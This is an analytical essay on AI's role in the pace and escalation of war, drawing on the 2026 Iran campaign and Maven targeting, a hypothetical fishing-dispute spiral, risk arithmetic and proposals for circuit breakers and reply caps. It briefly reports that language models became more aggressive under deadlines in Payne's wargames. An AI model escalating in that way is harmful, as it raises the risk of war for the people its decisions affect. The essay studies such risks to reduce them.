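The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best evidence so far of how AI affects the pace of fighting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

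Much of the targeting work used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, and suggests what to strike and with which weapon. Anthropic's Claude was one of the language models installed on it, according to Manson's sources. Central Command said AI first screened the incoming data and human analysts then checked the results.

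In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper says that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and that people will always make the final decision to shoot. Earlier, according to CSET, an American army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The Washington Institute cites an air force general who said that AI had cut the time needed to send threat information to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

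Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI sped up the campaign as a whole. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) assumes that Maven played a central part, but notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Most claims about speed come from the commanders who use the system. The number of targets hit also depended on how many aircraft and bombs were available and how many targets planners had chosen before the war.

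There is even less evidence about escalation. A campaign's speed does not by itself determine whether it spreads to new countries or weapons. The war began with a deliberate decision, and the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. No public evidence suggests that software pushed leaders into steps they would otherwise have avoided.

The fast strikes did not end the conflict quickly either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in late November. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

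Faster strikes could lead to escalation because a side that finishes its target list sooner must decide sooner whether to stop or to strike places it had previously spared. But no report shows that this caused a decision in the Iran war.

Fast decisions could also lead to mistakes that provoke retaliation. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 and cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) puts the toll at 168 or more and cautions that people now blame AI for such disasters even without evidence that anyone used it. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation. Iran's ambassador to the UN, who represents one side in the war, said in November that rapid advances in technology increase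 the risk of escalation.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 also suggests that a faster pace of fighting doesn't always lead to escalation. In Asia Times, Saima Afzal argues that faster data processing shortened the time between finding a target and striking it, yet the two governments still contained the conflict. She credits their restraint, private contacts and outside mediation, but worries that the next generation of systems may not leave enough time for these.

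### From a fishing dispute to a war

The pathways to conflict look more alarming when one leads to another. A hypothetical crisis between two coastal states could develop in four steps.

1. Better fish-finding software has helped both fleets overdraw a shared stock. Each government accuses the other of cheating and sends armed patrol drones to protect its boats.
2. Two drones collide while trying to block each other. One classifies the collision as an attack and fires, as its rules allow.
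3. Alerts reach both navies within seconds. Each navy's software recommends moving ships and missiles to a higher state of readiness, and each then detects the other's preparations.
4. Advisers tell one leader that the other side could destroy much of the fleet within 20 minutes. The leader has to decide before anyone has established what the first drone did.

Parts of the third step are already under development. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the US Navy wants AI to anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend responses in near real time. By the fourth step, the leader faces a deadline and an incident that could easily be an accident. Deadlines may have made language models more aggressive in Payne's games.

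To see how the steps combine, suppose that there are 20 serious disputes a year, that 5 per cent of them lead to armed clashes, and that 10 per cent of those clashes become wars.

| | Disputes a year | Become clashes | Clashes that become wars | Wars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.10 |
| All three rise by half | 30 | 7.5% | 15% | 0.34 |
| The first two rise by half, but better information halves the third | 30 | 7.5% | 5% | 0.11 |

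Three moderate increases together more than triple the number of wars, from one every ten years to about one every three. But an improvement at one step cancels most of the damage from increases at the other two. That improvement would have the same effect at any step, because the total is the three factors multiplied together. A government could therefore concentrate on whichever step is easiest to change, even if it cannot prevent the original dispute.

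The calculation treats the three factors as steady, but they would probably rise and fall together. Suppose all three are 50% above their starting values in tense years and 50% below them in calm years. If tense and calm years are equally common, each factor has the same average as before, but the average number of wars rises from 0.10 to 0.175 a year. Looking only at each factor's average would miss this added risk, because most of the wars would come in the tense years.

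The starting figures are almost certainly too high for fisheries, since none of the Cod Wars became a war. They are too low for a clash between states already close to fighting. The calculations show how changes in the steps combine, but they do not estimate how likely a war is.

### When rivals' systems make the same mistake

Rival governments may use the same AI model, or models trained on much of the same data. This has already happened in a limited form. Claude was part of the American targeting system in the Iran war, and Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. There is no sign that the two uses led both sides to make the same error.

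Suppose each navy's model has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless manoeuvre for the start of an attack. If the models fail independently, both sides will be wrong 1 per cent of the time and exactly one side will be wrong 18 per cent of the time. If both use the same model and it always makes the same mistakes, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Shared errors matter most when one calm side could have stopped the exchange. In the feedback example, a side that replies with 0.8 times the force it received can offset one that replies with 1.2 times. If both sides misread the situation and reply with 1.2 times, the force grows by 44 per cent with every pair of replies. Both sides would misread the situation together ten times as often if they used the same model as they would with independent models.

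Using the same model also lowers the chance that at least one side makes the mistake from 19 to 10 per cent, which would be safer if a single error were enough to start a war. Similar systems might also predict each other better. In practice, two navies' models would rarely fail in exactly the same way, because they would receive different instructions and different data, including clearer data about their own side's movements than about their rival's.

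A government cannot easily find out which model its rival uses, but it can reduce the danger by checking its own system against an independent one, as Scharre recommends for nuclear warning. The check helps only if the government's procedures allow time for it.

### Deliberate delays and limits on automatic reply

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the trading race by having exchanges collect orders and process them together at short intervals, such as every 100 milliseconds, instead of one by one. A trader who is one millisecond faster would then gain an advantage only if news arrived in the last millisecond of an interval, which would happen about 1 per cent of the time. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that market designs that eliminate these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

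This works because the exchange can apply the delay to everyone. In their Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton suggest that treaties could do something similar for war by requiring every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker linked to a measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants, fronts and kinds of weapon involved. If the measure rose too fast, the systems would pause or scale back attacks but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

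An aggressor could exploit such a pause by seizing an island quickly and relying on the circuit breaker to hold back the response. Brown and his co-authors would allow defenders a proportional reply, but acknowledge that the rule might still cause some short-term defeats. Few governments are likely to accept that risk, especially since a rival could secretly remove the circuit breaker from its own software. The proposal is more useful as a list of what a workable limit would have to measure than as a treaty that states might soon sign.

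A government could adopt narrower limits by itself, such as letting machines shoot down incoming missiles at once but requiring a person to approve any strike on the ship or base that launched them. Retaliation, unlike interception, can often wait if enough forces will survive to carry it out. Horowitz likewise expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI.

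Limits on the strength of automatic replies need a margin for error. A rule that each reply must match the last attack keeps the multiplier at 1 if both sides estimate attacks accurately. If both overestimate each attack by 20 per cent, the multiplier becomes 1.2 and the exchange grows, as in the first example. Capping each reply at 80 per cent of the estimated attack would lower the multiplier to 0.96.

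Delay alone does not change the multiplier. If two sides can reply only once an hour, they will still reach a force of 8.9 after 12 hours unless somebody changes the rules. A delay helps only if officials use it to check the evidence, contact the other side or order their own forces to hold back.

Some officers see a need for more caution. Admiral Frank Bradley leads US Special Operations Command, where the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo originated. AP quotes him as saying that people must be confident AI will deliver violence only where they intend it. Testing can provide some of that confidence, but a state racing its rival has a reason to cut testing short.

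Keeping armed forces apart can create a delay that the other side can see. If both states kept their armed vessels 50 kilometres from a disputed fishing ground, a boat travelling at 40 knots would need about 40 minutes to reach it, and satellites or coastal radar could often show whether each side was complying. Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the rules for encounters at sea, in which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Such an agreement could also include rules on distance. These rules would provide much less delay against missiles, which can cross the same 50 kilometres in under four minutes.
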